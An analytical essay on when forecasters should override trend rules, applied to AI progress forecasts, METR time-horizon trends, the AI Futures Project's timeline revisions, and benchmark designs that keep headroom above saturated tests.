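Business forecasting provides far more data on overrides than hurricane forecasting does. In many companies, software forecasts the demand for each product and planners then adjust the figures. For *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (2009), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies. On average, the adjustments improved accuracy in three of the four.

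Larger adjustments tended to improve forecasts more, while small ones often made them worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which Fildes and colleagues saw as a sign of optimism.

The effect of an adjustment's size fits Meehl's argument. A planner who makes a large change probably knows something specific that the software doesn't, such as the loss of a major customer. Small changes more often react to noise. If an adjustment is unrelated to the correction the forecast needs, the average of *au* is zero and the adjustment adds *a*² to the expected squared error. Each small change does little damage, but a planner may make thousands.

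The large adjustments helped because of the information behind them, so planners shouldn't conclude that they should make their adjustments larger. Doubling a poorly founded adjustment quadruples the error it adds. A company could instead require a written reason for every change, which would discourage tinkering and let the company check later which kinds of reasons led to better forecasts.

The bias towards upward adjustments probably doesn't carry over to AI in the same form. Sales planners may like to predict high sales, but an AI developer has mixed incentives. It gains from high estimates when it sells a model, and from low ones when a high estimate would oblige it to add safeguards. An adjustment deserves more suspicion when its direction suits the forecaster.

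### Correcting a rule after a structural break

Economists call a lasting change in the process behind their data a structural break. They often respond by adding a forecasting rule's latest error to its next forecast. Clements and Hendry (1996), in *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change*, showed that this correction can reduce bias after a break but makes forecasts more variable.

Suppose a measure has jumped by an amount δ that the rule doesn't include, and that each observation also contains independent random noise with variance σ². The expected squared errors are

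- without the correction: δ² + σ²
- with the correction: 2σ².

The correction removes the jump but adds the noise in the latest observation, so it helps only if the jump is larger than the typical noise. If the noise has a standard deviation σ of 2 points, a 5-point jump gives an expected squared error of 29 without the correction and 8 with it. For a 1-point jump, the errors are 5 and 8, so the forecaster does better without the correction. Averaging the last *k* errors since the break lowers the expected squared error with the correction to σ²(1 + 1/*k*), but the forecaster has to wait for *k* observations.

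A change in the rate of growth is harder to correct for. In the earlier example, a measure had been rising by 8 points a year and then rose by 16. The old line predicts a total rise of 16 points by the end of the following year. Adding the latest error of 8 points raises the prediction to 24, which is right if the jump was a one-time event but 8 too low if the rate has doubled. The correction improves the forecast in both cases. Predicting 32 assumes the rate has doubled, and by the earlier reasoning it is better than predicting 24 only if the chance of this is above one half.

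A ceiling can cause a forecaster to correct in the wrong direction. If the test in this example cannot measure more than 18 points, the corrected forecast of 24 will look 6 points too high, and the forecaster will adjust the next forecast downward even though this one was right or too low. Automatic corrections therefore need a measure that still has headroom.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

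Otis's forecasters could check the technique against aircraft measurements while the storm was still at sea. AI evaluators have no equivalent check. They can give a model a harder test or study its work inside a company, as METR did at Anthropic, but both depend on choices about tasks and elicitation that can make a model look too weak. If two AI tests disagree, evaluators may not know which one to believe.

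Meteorologists have also seen enough storms over the decades to estimate how often clouds are misleading, and so to judge how large *p* is when a storm seems to be intensifying rapidly. AI developers release only a handful of leading models a year, many of them built with similar methods, so there have been too few alarms about AI progress to calculate a reliable false-alarm rate. Without that rate, it is hard to say when a full override is justified.

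Limits on change are also easier to defend for hurricanes than for AI, because the physics of storms stays the same. Even so, Hurricane Patricia crossed water warmer than any previously observed in that area in mid-October, and it broke the records on which such limits depend. No comparable physical constraint keeps next year's rate of AI progress close to last year's. A cap based on the fastest improvement so far would therefore be much less trustworthy for AI, and evaluators who use one should at least publish the uncapped estimate beside it, as hurricane forecasters can do with their raw T-numbers.

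## Forecasts of AI progress: rules kept, rules changed and how they scored

AI forecasters seldom put a hard cap on change, but an old trend line can hold their estimates down in much the same way. Suppose the time horizon of the best models doubles every four months, while a forecaster still uses METR's original estimate of seven. After *t* months, the forecast is too low by a factor of

2^(t/4 − t/7).

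If a forecast assumes that models' time horizon doubles every seven months but it actually doubles every four, the actual horizon will be 2.4 times the forecast after one year, 5.9 times after two and 14.5 times after three. The forecast dates will also be too late. Going from a one-hour horizon to a month of work, or about 167 hours, takes 7.4 doublings, which would take 52 months at the forecast rate but only 30 at the actual one.

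If a forecaster enters the latest horizon every January but keeps the seven-month doubling time, the forecasts will never be too low by more than a factor of 2.4 within the year. They will still be too low every year, which suggests that the slope is wrong.

Refitting the line to all the data corrects the slope slowly. Suppose horizons doubled every seven months for four years and then every four months for one year. A line through all five years gives a doubling time of 6.5 months, and adding a second fast year lowers it only to 5.9. A line through the last year alone gives the correct four months, because the example has no noise. With noisy measurements arriving at a steady rate, a slope from one year of data is about 11 times as uncertain as a slope from five.

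### Forecasts made before ChatGPT

In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks, to be checked on 30 June each year from 2022 to 2025. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for $5,000 on each question. His follow-up, Bounded Regret's *AI forecasting two years in*, singles out two of the benchmarks, MATH (contest problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice exams).

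The best MATH score was then about 7%, and the forecasters expected 52% by 2025, which Steinhardt thought was surprisingly bold. Within a year, in June 2022, a Google model scored 50.3%. Steady progress towards the forecast would have brought the score to only about 17% by that date. Progress on MMLU also beat the forecast, but image classifiers were slow to improve at handling deliberately misleading inputs.

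The forecasting tool may have contributed to the errors. In a comment on *AI forecasting one year in*, a participant explained that Hypermind's interface limited how wide a forecast could be. The participant saw a 40% chance that a wider range would have included the MMLU result, but was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above their 95th percentile. A better explanation for the MATH miss is that the forecasters had no data on step-by-step reasoning, the technique that was about to raise the scores. When they made their predictions, the only published results came from models that didn't use it.

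The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), with 80 superforecasters (people with proven records of accurate prediction) and 89 experts. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* describes four stages in which participants tried to predict well and to write arguments that improved other people's predictions. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

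By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had resolved. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that language models scored much higher than participants expected on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading long texts. Most participants shared this mistake, and months of discussion and rewards for persuasive arguments evidently did not correct it.

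Forecasters had not always underestimated AI progress. In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, a forecasting website. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) mentions a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved Metaculus questions on AI, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Correcting for that apparent bias in the summer of 2021 would have made the MATH forecast worse.

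One outdated input can make an otherwise careful forecast badly wrong. A comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 predictions* quotes a retrospective on Ajeya Cotra's "bioanchors" model, which estimated when developers could afford the computing power for transformative AI. Cotra predicted spending and chip prices well, but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, based mainly on one paper about a single image-recognition task. According to the retrospective, the real rate was 200%. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to a 3.7-fold improvement, and 200% a year to a 243-fold improvement.

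### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Forecasters did much better on benchmarks in 2025. At the end of 2024, the organisation AI Digest began a survey in which 421 people predicted results for the following year. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results:

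| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

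The starting scores for RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath include OpenAI's o3 model, whose results arrived while the survey was open.

Of all the benchmarks, respondents forecast Cybench worst. Epoch AI guesses from the reasons they gave that many did not extrapolate the existing trend because they thought the test was hard. They also expected developers to avoid publishing high scores that would suggest a talent for cyberattacks. Departing from the trend probably made their forecasts worse.

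The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified, 88%, was too high, perhaps partly because faulty items put a ceiling on scores. Epoch AI doubted this explanation because it estimated that 5 to 10% of items were faulty. OpenAI's later audit suggested a ceiling of about 84%, but models had collectively solved 87% of the items, so at least some of the faulty ones could be passed. Some forecasters also overlooked a limit on RE-Bench, predicting average scores above the maximum possible of about 1.8.

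The revenue forecast started from an outdated baseline and assumed too little growth. The $4.7 billion baseline used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and by December the total was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling the correct baseline would have given $19.2 billion, which was still too low because revenue grew 4.8-fold.

In its recurring survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what 80% time horizon the best model would have at the end of 2026. By May 2026, the best model had nearly reached the median forecast, so that forecast can be right only if the measured horizon hardly grows over the remaining seven months.

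Summaries of such panels need care. In February 2026 the institute published results that included superforecasters' views on when AI would beat them at ForecastBench, its test of forecasting skill. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects to calling these views "bullish" and argues that the full report was far more nuanced than the institute's blog post. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the dispute.

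In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public expected much too little progress. Experts came closer but also expected too little. Leaders of AI companies expected progress slightly too soon, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. Experts also came closer than superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. One plausible reason is that superforecasters rely heavily on how often things changed in the past, which works well in geopolitics but badly when growth speeds up. Company leaders also see unreleased models, although their jobs reward optimism.

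Todd's numbers were also too low. In March 2025 he projected the levels AI systems would reach by the end of 2026 with a "continuation of trend". Critics accused him of believing company hype, but AI systems passed those levels early.

### Researchers who expected little acceleration in 2026

Several people who study AI progress full time were surprised in 2026. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits ten predictions its author made in mid-January. By early March, her forecast of the 50% time horizon on software tasks already looked too conservative. She also thought for a while that AI had disproved her prediction that it would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, but on closer inspection the case was ambiguous. The time horizon forecast was easier to score because it predicted a number on METR's chart, while the mathematics forecast described an achievement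 in words.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a more specific error. Its author had expected time horizons on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check to be about four times as long as on METR's suite. They now seemed about 20 times as long, and a factor well above 100 was plausible. Most of the improvement on these tasks had not shown up in METR's average. The author concluded that AI was further along than he had thought and would probably progress faster that year.

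Expectations about research speed were modest too. According to thezvi, METR's team did not expect substantial acceleration before its study inside Anthropic, and Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Even 1.3 is well below METR's central estimate, though METR considers it possible.

thezvi argues that these researchers should have changed their minds months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid internal progress all along. That is easier to say afterwards. Companies have commercial reasons to make such claims, and METR's study was valuable because outsiders had little means of checking them. But after Anthropic's September estimate of at least 1.5 times, a range that ended at 1.3 needed revising.

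### Four ways to replace a trend

The simplest override is to fit the trend over a shorter window. Forecasters who think the trend has changed drop the older models and fit a steeper line to the newer ones, still assuming exponential growth. The resulting estimate is noisier because it is based on fewer models.

A faster-than-exponential curve drops that assumption. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Ten doublings then take 26 months instead of 40. The times add up to

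4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 40 months,

so the curve reaches an infinite horizon after 40 months. That sounds absurd, but it could describe a system that has learned to do tasks of any length by breaking them into parts. A small change in the assumed 10% matters a great deal. At 5%, the curve takes 80 months to reach infinity, and the data so far can hardly distinguish between the two.

Forecasters can also lower the requirement for a milestone, even if no measurement of the models changes. If they decide that automating programming requires a one-year time horizon instead of a three-year one, the forecast date moves 1.6 doublings earlier, or about six months at four months per doubling. This is the hardest override to check, because nobody knows what horizon the milestone requires.

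A second data series offers some protection against the faults of the first. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and estimates how fast the excess over 1 doubles. If uplift is 1.5 today and the excess doubles every six months, uplift will be 2 in six months, 3 in a year and 5 in 18 months. Uplift has no maximum score, but much of the evidence for it comes from engineers' own estimates of how much AI helps them.

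### The AI Futures Project's revisions

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead work at the AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI. The project has used all four kinds of override and usually explains them. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which coding agents speed up AI research in 2027 and, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives by early 2028.

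That date was never the whole group's central forecast. In an interview for AXRP's *50* (2026), Eli Lifland said that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By publication Kokotajlo had moved his median to 2028, after new models proved disappointing. The team had nearly finished the scenario before METR published its time-horizon chart, so the dates did not come from extending that chart.

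The later revisions mix new evidence with new assumptions:

| Revision | New data | Changed assumptions | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | | Less speed-up of research before AI fully automates coding | Automated coding 3 to 5 years later than in the previous model |
| April 2026 | METR's enlarged suite and three new models | Faster doubling; shorter horizon needed | Automated coding about 1.5 years earlier |
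| August 2026 | Coding uplift and revenue | New ways to estimate what automated coding requires | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | METR's study of Anthropic | New extrapolation methods | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes much of the December delay to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could take over coding completely. METR's later findings suggest that this change went in the wrong direction. The change mattered because faster research brings every later milestone forward.

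AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Coding counts as automated once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Both men had assumed that time horizons doubled every 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo shortened this to four months and Lifland to 4.5, partly because METR's enlarged suite showed a faster trend and new models continued it. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% time horizon he thought necessary for automated coding from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

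A rough calculation shows that the shorter doubling time mattered more than the lower requirement. Suppose the current 80% horizon is one hour and a working year has 2,000 hours. With a doubling time of 5.5 months, a three-year horizon is 69 months away. A four-month doubling time cuts this to 50 months, and the lower requirement cuts it to 44. So about three quarters of the shift comes from the shorter doubling time, which has good support in the data, and the rest from the lower requirement, which was based on one man's reaction to a model. The project's full model also lets research speed up, which is one reason its dates moved less than in this calculation.

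Forecasts can change without any new evidence. In a comment on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), another forecaster first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland. After looking more closely at his own numbers, he found that he was close to Lifland on both main milestones, and said his views weren't very stable. A one-year difference between two forecasters' medians may therefore mean little.

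### The November update

On 10 November, five days after METR's report on Anthropic, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier again. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. This milestone is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds of reaching it before 2029.

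In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call METR's report the biggest single reason. They calculate that AI had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. METR's central figures give roughly the same result, since 80% of an increase of 0.9 is about 0.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, which was the most aggressive.

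They compare several ways of extending the trend, all of which assume that nobody deliberately slows development:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Filter the existing model for runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point of the capability index | July or December 2027 |
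| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of AI's help exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker than it looks because most of these methods use data about Anthropic, and several depend on what its staff believe about their own productivity. If Anthropic measures its progress badly, several rows will be wrong together.

The first method deserves the most caution. It keeps the old model, discards every simulation that doesn't match METR's estimate, and takes the predicted date from the rest. Fewer than one in 25 simulations matched, even in the fastest version, so the result depends on the model's most extreme cases. When the researchers also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the predicted date moved later, because growth between May and November was slower than in most of the matching simulations.

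A surprising measurement can also be a false alarm. Suppose METR's methods always detect a 1.7-fold speed-up when it has happened, but also detect one 10% of the time when it hasn't. If the prior chance of a speed-up was 4%, METR's report would make it only 29% likely to be real. If the prior was 20%, the report would make it 71% likely. The higher prior is easier to defend, since the project had already found its forecasts too slow in April. But Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence that nobody outside METR and Anthropic can estimate the false-alarm rate well.

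Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the METR report "is missing too much". Cotra, who is alarmed by the findings, agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better concrete evidence. Lifland and his colleagues warned that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to undermine their main conclusions. They also had not firmly concluded why their August model had failed, so the same error may affect their new dates.

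Other forecasters moved less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under 50%". He thinks the update was in the right direction but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

### Forecasts that ran too fast

*AI 2027* looked too fast for most of its first year. In January 2026, tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa*, a Croatian article based on a report in *The Guardian*, quoted Kokotajlo as saying that things were going somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. At the time, he and his co-authors expected fully autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034. Malcolm Murray, a contributor to the *International AI Safety Report*, said many people had moved their forecasts later over the previous year as they realised how uneven AI performance was. Median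 Metaculus forecasts for the arrival of general AI had also moved later.

The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario and found that events were moving about 65% as fast as predicted. Second Thoughts points out that this average relied heavily on benchmark scores and data-centre construction. Uplift, the help AI gave to people's work, was 17% of what the scenario had predicted by then. Revenue was 80% of its predicted level and later exceeded the prediction.

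In November the project calculated that AI's contribution to the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Part of the reversal must come from new evidence, since METR's access to Anthropic gave the project an estimate it lacked for the earlier grading. Forecasters who moved their dates later in 2025 and then earlier in 2026 may have reacted twice to weak evidence about the same quantity.

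*AI 2027* still looks much too fast in its forecast of the length of real tasks AI can complete. It predicted that coding systems would complete tasks of several months by late 2026. Based on his figures for 80% success at OpenAI and Google, Naam calculates that it overestimates the length of tasks AI can do in real research by more than 100 times. At four months per doubling, a factor of 100 is about 27 months of progress. Redwood Research finds a much smaller gap between METR's tasks and randomly selected work at AI companies, a factor of two or three at 50% success. *AI 2027* had warned that times on benchmarks and in real work could differ a lot.

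*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) also gives mixed ratings to an earlier essay, *Situational Awareness*, which predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. Of the essay's eight main predictions, it rates three as on track, four as open or too early to grade, and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong.

### Is the faster rate temporary?

Some forecasters accept that progress sped up in 2024 but expect it to slow again. They argue that developers at first used only a small share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, so they could increase that part much faster than the total. Suppose total training compute grows fourfold a year. If the share that goes to reinforcement learning rises from 1% to 10% that year, reinforcement learning gets 40 times as much compute. Once the share reaches 50%, it can at most double. If it doubles the next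 year, reinforcement learning gets eight times as much compute, and after that its compute can grow no faster than the total.

Ord has argued that recent gains come mainly from letting models compute for longer when they answer. That would limit growth, because users have to pay for the extra computation for every answer.

Both arguments are reasonable about the long run, but neither establishes when progress will slow. One forecaster who made the case early in 2026 expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 and a return to seven-month doublings. METR's November estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time shows no sign of this so far, and neither does Epoch AI's index. If AI now speeds up research, that could also offset the loss of easy gains from reinforcement learning.

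A forecaster who expects the old growth rate to resume should extend it from the current level, not from the old trend line, because the years of faster growth raised that level. After two years of doubling every 3.5 months, time horizons are about 11 times as long as they would be after two years of doubling every seven months.

### Did changing the rule improve the forecasts?

The April revision allows a partial test, because the AI Futures Project stated its doubling times in advance. From April to November, the various assumptions imply this much growth:

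| Doubling time | Growth in seven months |
|---|---|
| 7 months (METR's original estimate) | 2.0-fold |
| 5.5 months (the project's earlier assumption) | 2.4-fold |
| 4.5 months (Lifland in April) | 2.9-fold |
| 4 months (Kokotajlo in April) | 3.4-fold |
| 3.6 months (METR in November) | 3.8-fold |
| 89 days (METR's January estimate for the period since 2024) | 5.3-fold |

Both forecasters came closer to METR's November rate than they would have by keeping their old assumption or by switching completely to the fastest estimate from January. This fits the earlier finding that a partial adjustment can beat a full one. But METR's November trend includes models that were already public in April, so it doesn't measure only the growth between April and November.

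Overriding a trend to predict slower progress has worked less well than overriding it to predict faster progress. The respondents who judged Cybench too hard for its trend to continue were wrong, and the project's December assumption about research speed now looks wrong too. In both cases, people had a general reason to expect difficulty but no specific evidence that progress was slowing.

These forecasts provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would. The 2021 and 2022 exercises both included MATH and MMLU, so the same advances in language models caused misses in both. The forecasts for 2026 also share a few surprises, such as Claude Opus 4.6. People may also be more likely to publish a review of their predictions after a striking result than after an ordinary year. Counting each year's surprise once leaves perhaps four or five independent tests, including the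 2025 benchmark forecasts, which were mostly accurate.

On balance, forecasters who switched to a faster trend after several models had exceeded the old one have done better than those who kept it. The record supports that correction for forecasts of benchmarks and time horizons about a year ahead. It provides very little evidence about larger changes, such as using curves that reach infinity or lowering the requirements for full automation, because none of the dates forecast for a superhuman researcher has arrived yet. Those forecasts may be hard to score even when their dates arrive, because the milestone depends on which researchers a company would rather keep, and a company could pass it without ever making that choice.

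## Trials of test designs that leave more room at the top

Switching to a faster trend helps forecasters only while some test can still measure the next improvement. Researchers have tried to keep such tests available in several ways, including longer tasks, unsolved problems and scores without a maximum. Only one of these trials directly tested its method on models that had departed from the earlier trend.

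### Predicting ability from correct answers

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, the study whose method misjudged the first reasoning models, tested whether a saturated benchmark still contains information about which model is stronger. The scores no longer do, but each model also leaves a transcript of its reasoning, tool use and answer. These transcripts can differ greatly even between models with full marks.

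The researchers used old results to simulate saturation. They grouped models by the half-year in which they were released, took seven or eight from one half-year as references, and tried to predict the ability of eight models from the next. An item counted as saturated if the three strongest reference models all solved it. The researchers gave the prediction methods only correct solutions to at most 100 saturated items. They then measured the newer models' ability on the harder items, which they had held back.

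In pairwise judging, a language model reads two correct solutions to the same item and decides which came from the more capable model. It sees each pair in both orders, in case it favours whichever solution comes first. If a new model wins *w* of *n* comparisons with a reference model, the log odds of winning are estimated as

ℓ = log[ (w + 1) / (n − w + 1) ].

The researchers already know the reference models' abilities, so they use comparisons among those models to estimate how much ℓ rises per unit of ability. If that slope is *k*, the new model's ability is roughly the reference model's ability plus ℓ/*k*. A model that wins 150 of 200 comparisons has an ℓ of about 1.1, so with a slope of 1 it would be about 1.1 units stronger than the reference. The method averages these estimates over all the reference models and benchmarks, then pulls the result towards the reference models' average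 ability to reduce the effect of noisy comparisons.

As a baseline, the researchers assumed that every new model had the average ability of the reference models. For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the baseline's mean squared error was 1.37, a typical miss of about 1.2 units. Pairwise judging cut the error to 0.26, a typical miss of about 0.5 units. Asking a judge to rate single transcripts from 1 to 10 gave an error of 1.01, and a formula based on features such as length and hedging words gave 0.86. Neither reliably beat the baseline on the study's main statistical test.

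Pairwise judging did best in coding and cybersecurity, where models take many steps and use tools. In science and mathematics, its advantage over the baseline could be due to chance. Under a stricter definition of saturation, which counted an item only if every reference model and every new model had solved it, the method's error rose from 0.19 to 0.49 times the baseline's. In science the error was then slightly above the baseline's, though in coding it was still only 0.19 times the baseline's. A benchmark that all models pass in full therefore yields less information than the headline result suggests, unless its tasks produce long and varied transcripts.

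### What happened when reasoning models arrived

The researchers repeated the exercise for earlier periods. In mathematics, the mean squared errors were:

| New models released in | Assuming no improvement | Pairwise judging |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Late 2024 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Early 2025 | 3.41 | 3.97 |
| Late 2025 | 2.23 | 0.27 |
| Early 2026 | 0.41 | 0.57 |

The early-2025 group included the five reasoning models that pairwise judging underestimated. The method's errors on those models were so large that, across the whole group, it did no better than assuming that nothing had improved.

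The formula based on transcript features did far worse. Its error in early 2025 was 578, which corresponds to a typical miss of 24 units. The study's strongest and weakest models in mathematics are only about six units apart on the same scale. Reasoning models write much more before they answer, so the formula was presumably extrapolating from the small differences in length among earlier models.

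Several parts of the pairwise method could have caused its failure. The judge, like the other reference models, predated reasoning models and may not have detected the strengths of their work. The slope *k* may also have changed. The pull towards the reference models' average always lowers the estimate for a model that is far better than they are. Averaging the verdicts of three judges reduced the error from 3.97 to 2.75, so the choice of judge probably explains part of the failure. Repeating the test with a newer judge and the same reference models would help separate these causes.

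The researchers could not have caught the problem with the usual checks, because they chose each judge by how well it predicted reference models left out of the calibration, and none of those were reasoning models. By late 2025 the reference group included reasoning models, and the error in mathematics fell to 0.27. Refitting the rule therefore seems to have worked, but for half a year before that, the rule would have misled anyone who relied on it.

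Old reference models make the estimates less accurate even without such a break. In science, the error for models from early 2026 was 0.25 with references from the preceding half-year and 10.39 with references from 2023. In a separate comparison, the method did about equally badly on models much older than its references and on models much newer. This suggests that a fixed estimation rule fails because new systems differ from those it was fitted to, whether or not they are stronger.

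### Longer tasks timed by people

The most direct way to fix a ceiling effect is to add harder items. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, give an example from two tests of graduate-level knowledge. On GPQA, a Claude Opus model scored 91.3% and a Qwen Plus model scored 90.4%, but on the harder SuperGPQA they were more than 20 points apart.

In time-horizon tests, harder tasks are longer ones, and people have to be paid to attempt them. Having two people attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of work. That would cost $160,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, or $480,000 at the $150 an hour that METR elsewhere assumes for a junior AI researcher. About half of the human attempts at the longer tasks in METR's original study succeeded. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, getting two successes per task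 would cost nearly $1 million at the higher rate, excluding the cost of writing and checking the tasks.

This spending would add only 3.6 months of headroom at METR's latest rate of progress, because going from 16-hour to 32-hour tasks is a single doubling. A year of extra headroom would require tasks ten times as long, about 160 hours each, and the same two attempts per task would then take 16,000 hours. To keep the same lead, METR would have to increase its spending on timing tenfold every year. A 160-hour task also takes a full-time worker four weeks, so models could saturate a new suite soon after its release, or even before.

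Asking experts to estimate how long a task takes is much cheaper, but their errors carry over directly to the time horizon. Longer tasks also don't fix the method's other weaknesses. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the topic of every task is public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on similar work, perhaps without meaning to. METR acknowledges that its tasks are much "cleaner" than real work and compares a model's time horizon to what a new hire or an outside contractor could do.

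### Choosing items to suit the model

Most items on a benchmark are too easy or too hard for any particular model. In adaptive testing, a program starts with a rough estimate of the model's ability and gives the model the most informative item at that level. After each answer, the program updates the estimate and uses it to choose the next item. Strong models soon get only hard items, and weak models get only easy ones.

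Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether a few well-chosen items could be used to estimate full scores on safety benchmarks, which measure behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. For several of the benchmarks, about ten items were enough, which cut the cost of testing by 97 to 99%.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, applied adaptive testing to capability benchmarks. They estimated item difficulties from the results of 102 models and then followed six other models through training. They measured saturation by the rank correlation between a model's progress through training and its score, which is 1 if the score rises at every checkpoint. With ten items per benchmark, the correlation was 0.76 for adaptive testing and 0.48 for another method of choosing items. With 460 items, it was 0.97 for adaptive testing and 0.88 for a third method.

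Adaptive testing thus helps evaluators see improvement that noise would otherwise hide, but it doesn't raise the ceiling, because it can't add information that the items don't contain. In the earlier example of 100 items with difficulties from −2 to 2, a model of ability 5 would get the 20 hardest items first. Those provide 62% of the whole test's information about the model, so adaptive testing saves a lot of work. But the standard error of the model's ability estimate is 1.05 after those 20 items and still 0.83 after all 100.

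Wang and colleagues try to remove it by generating new items when a model is too strong for the existing ones. For instruction following, their program starts from one of 823 simple requests and adds up to three of 83 constraints, such as a length limit. It then runs the model repeatedly and scores the item by

r = 1 − 2|p − 0.5|,

where *p* is the share of runs that the model passes. The score is highest when the model passes half the time. If an item is too easy, the program becomes more likely to add further constraints, and if it is too hard, fewer.

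The program then estimates the new item's difficulty by giving it to nine reference models, with 40 attempts each. This works when the new model is only a little ahead of the reference models. If it is two units stronger than the best one, that reference model should pass an item at the new model's level about five times in 40. At four units, the expected number of passes is less than one, and the difficulty estimate becomes very uncertain. A model far ahead of the reference models would therefore still exceed the scale's range, though at a higher level than with a fixed set of items. Stacking constraints also makes items harder in a narrow way, because a model that can satisfy several constraints at once may not be good at anything else.

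### Problems that nobody has solved

*FrontierMath*, Epoch AI's announcement of a pilot set of unsolved problems, notes that by the end of 2025 AI systems were solving problems written to be solvable only by top human experts. Unsolved problems don't require a test writer who is better than the model, as long as someone can check the answers.

In the Erdős set, Adamczewski and Bloom require proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets computers verify mathematical arguments. Bloom chose the 68 conjectures for difficulty and interest from 652 open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours of working time.

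Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the first results, in which GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures and four other models resolved none. The set has plenty of headroom, but it also has a floor. A model with a 4% chance on each conjecture would still score zero about 6% of the time, so the four zeros are weak evidence of how those models compare with one another or with Astra.

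The requirement for a formal proof also lowers scores. An OpenAI model had earlier settled another Erdős problem with an 18-page proof in ordinary mathematical language. Translating it into Lean took 1.2 million lines of code, mostly because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had formalised. A model could therefore make a discovery and get no credit because it couldn't formalise the proof within the budget.

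The set is losing headroom because, unlike with ordinary benchmarks, other people are also working on the problems. According to Epoch AI, 17 of the 68 conjectures had been resolved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs. Astra's 3% in September was therefore a poor upper bound on what AI could do. OpenAI's results don't show that Astra's score was mistaken, because OpenAI used an unreleased model and did not follow the benchmark's protocol.

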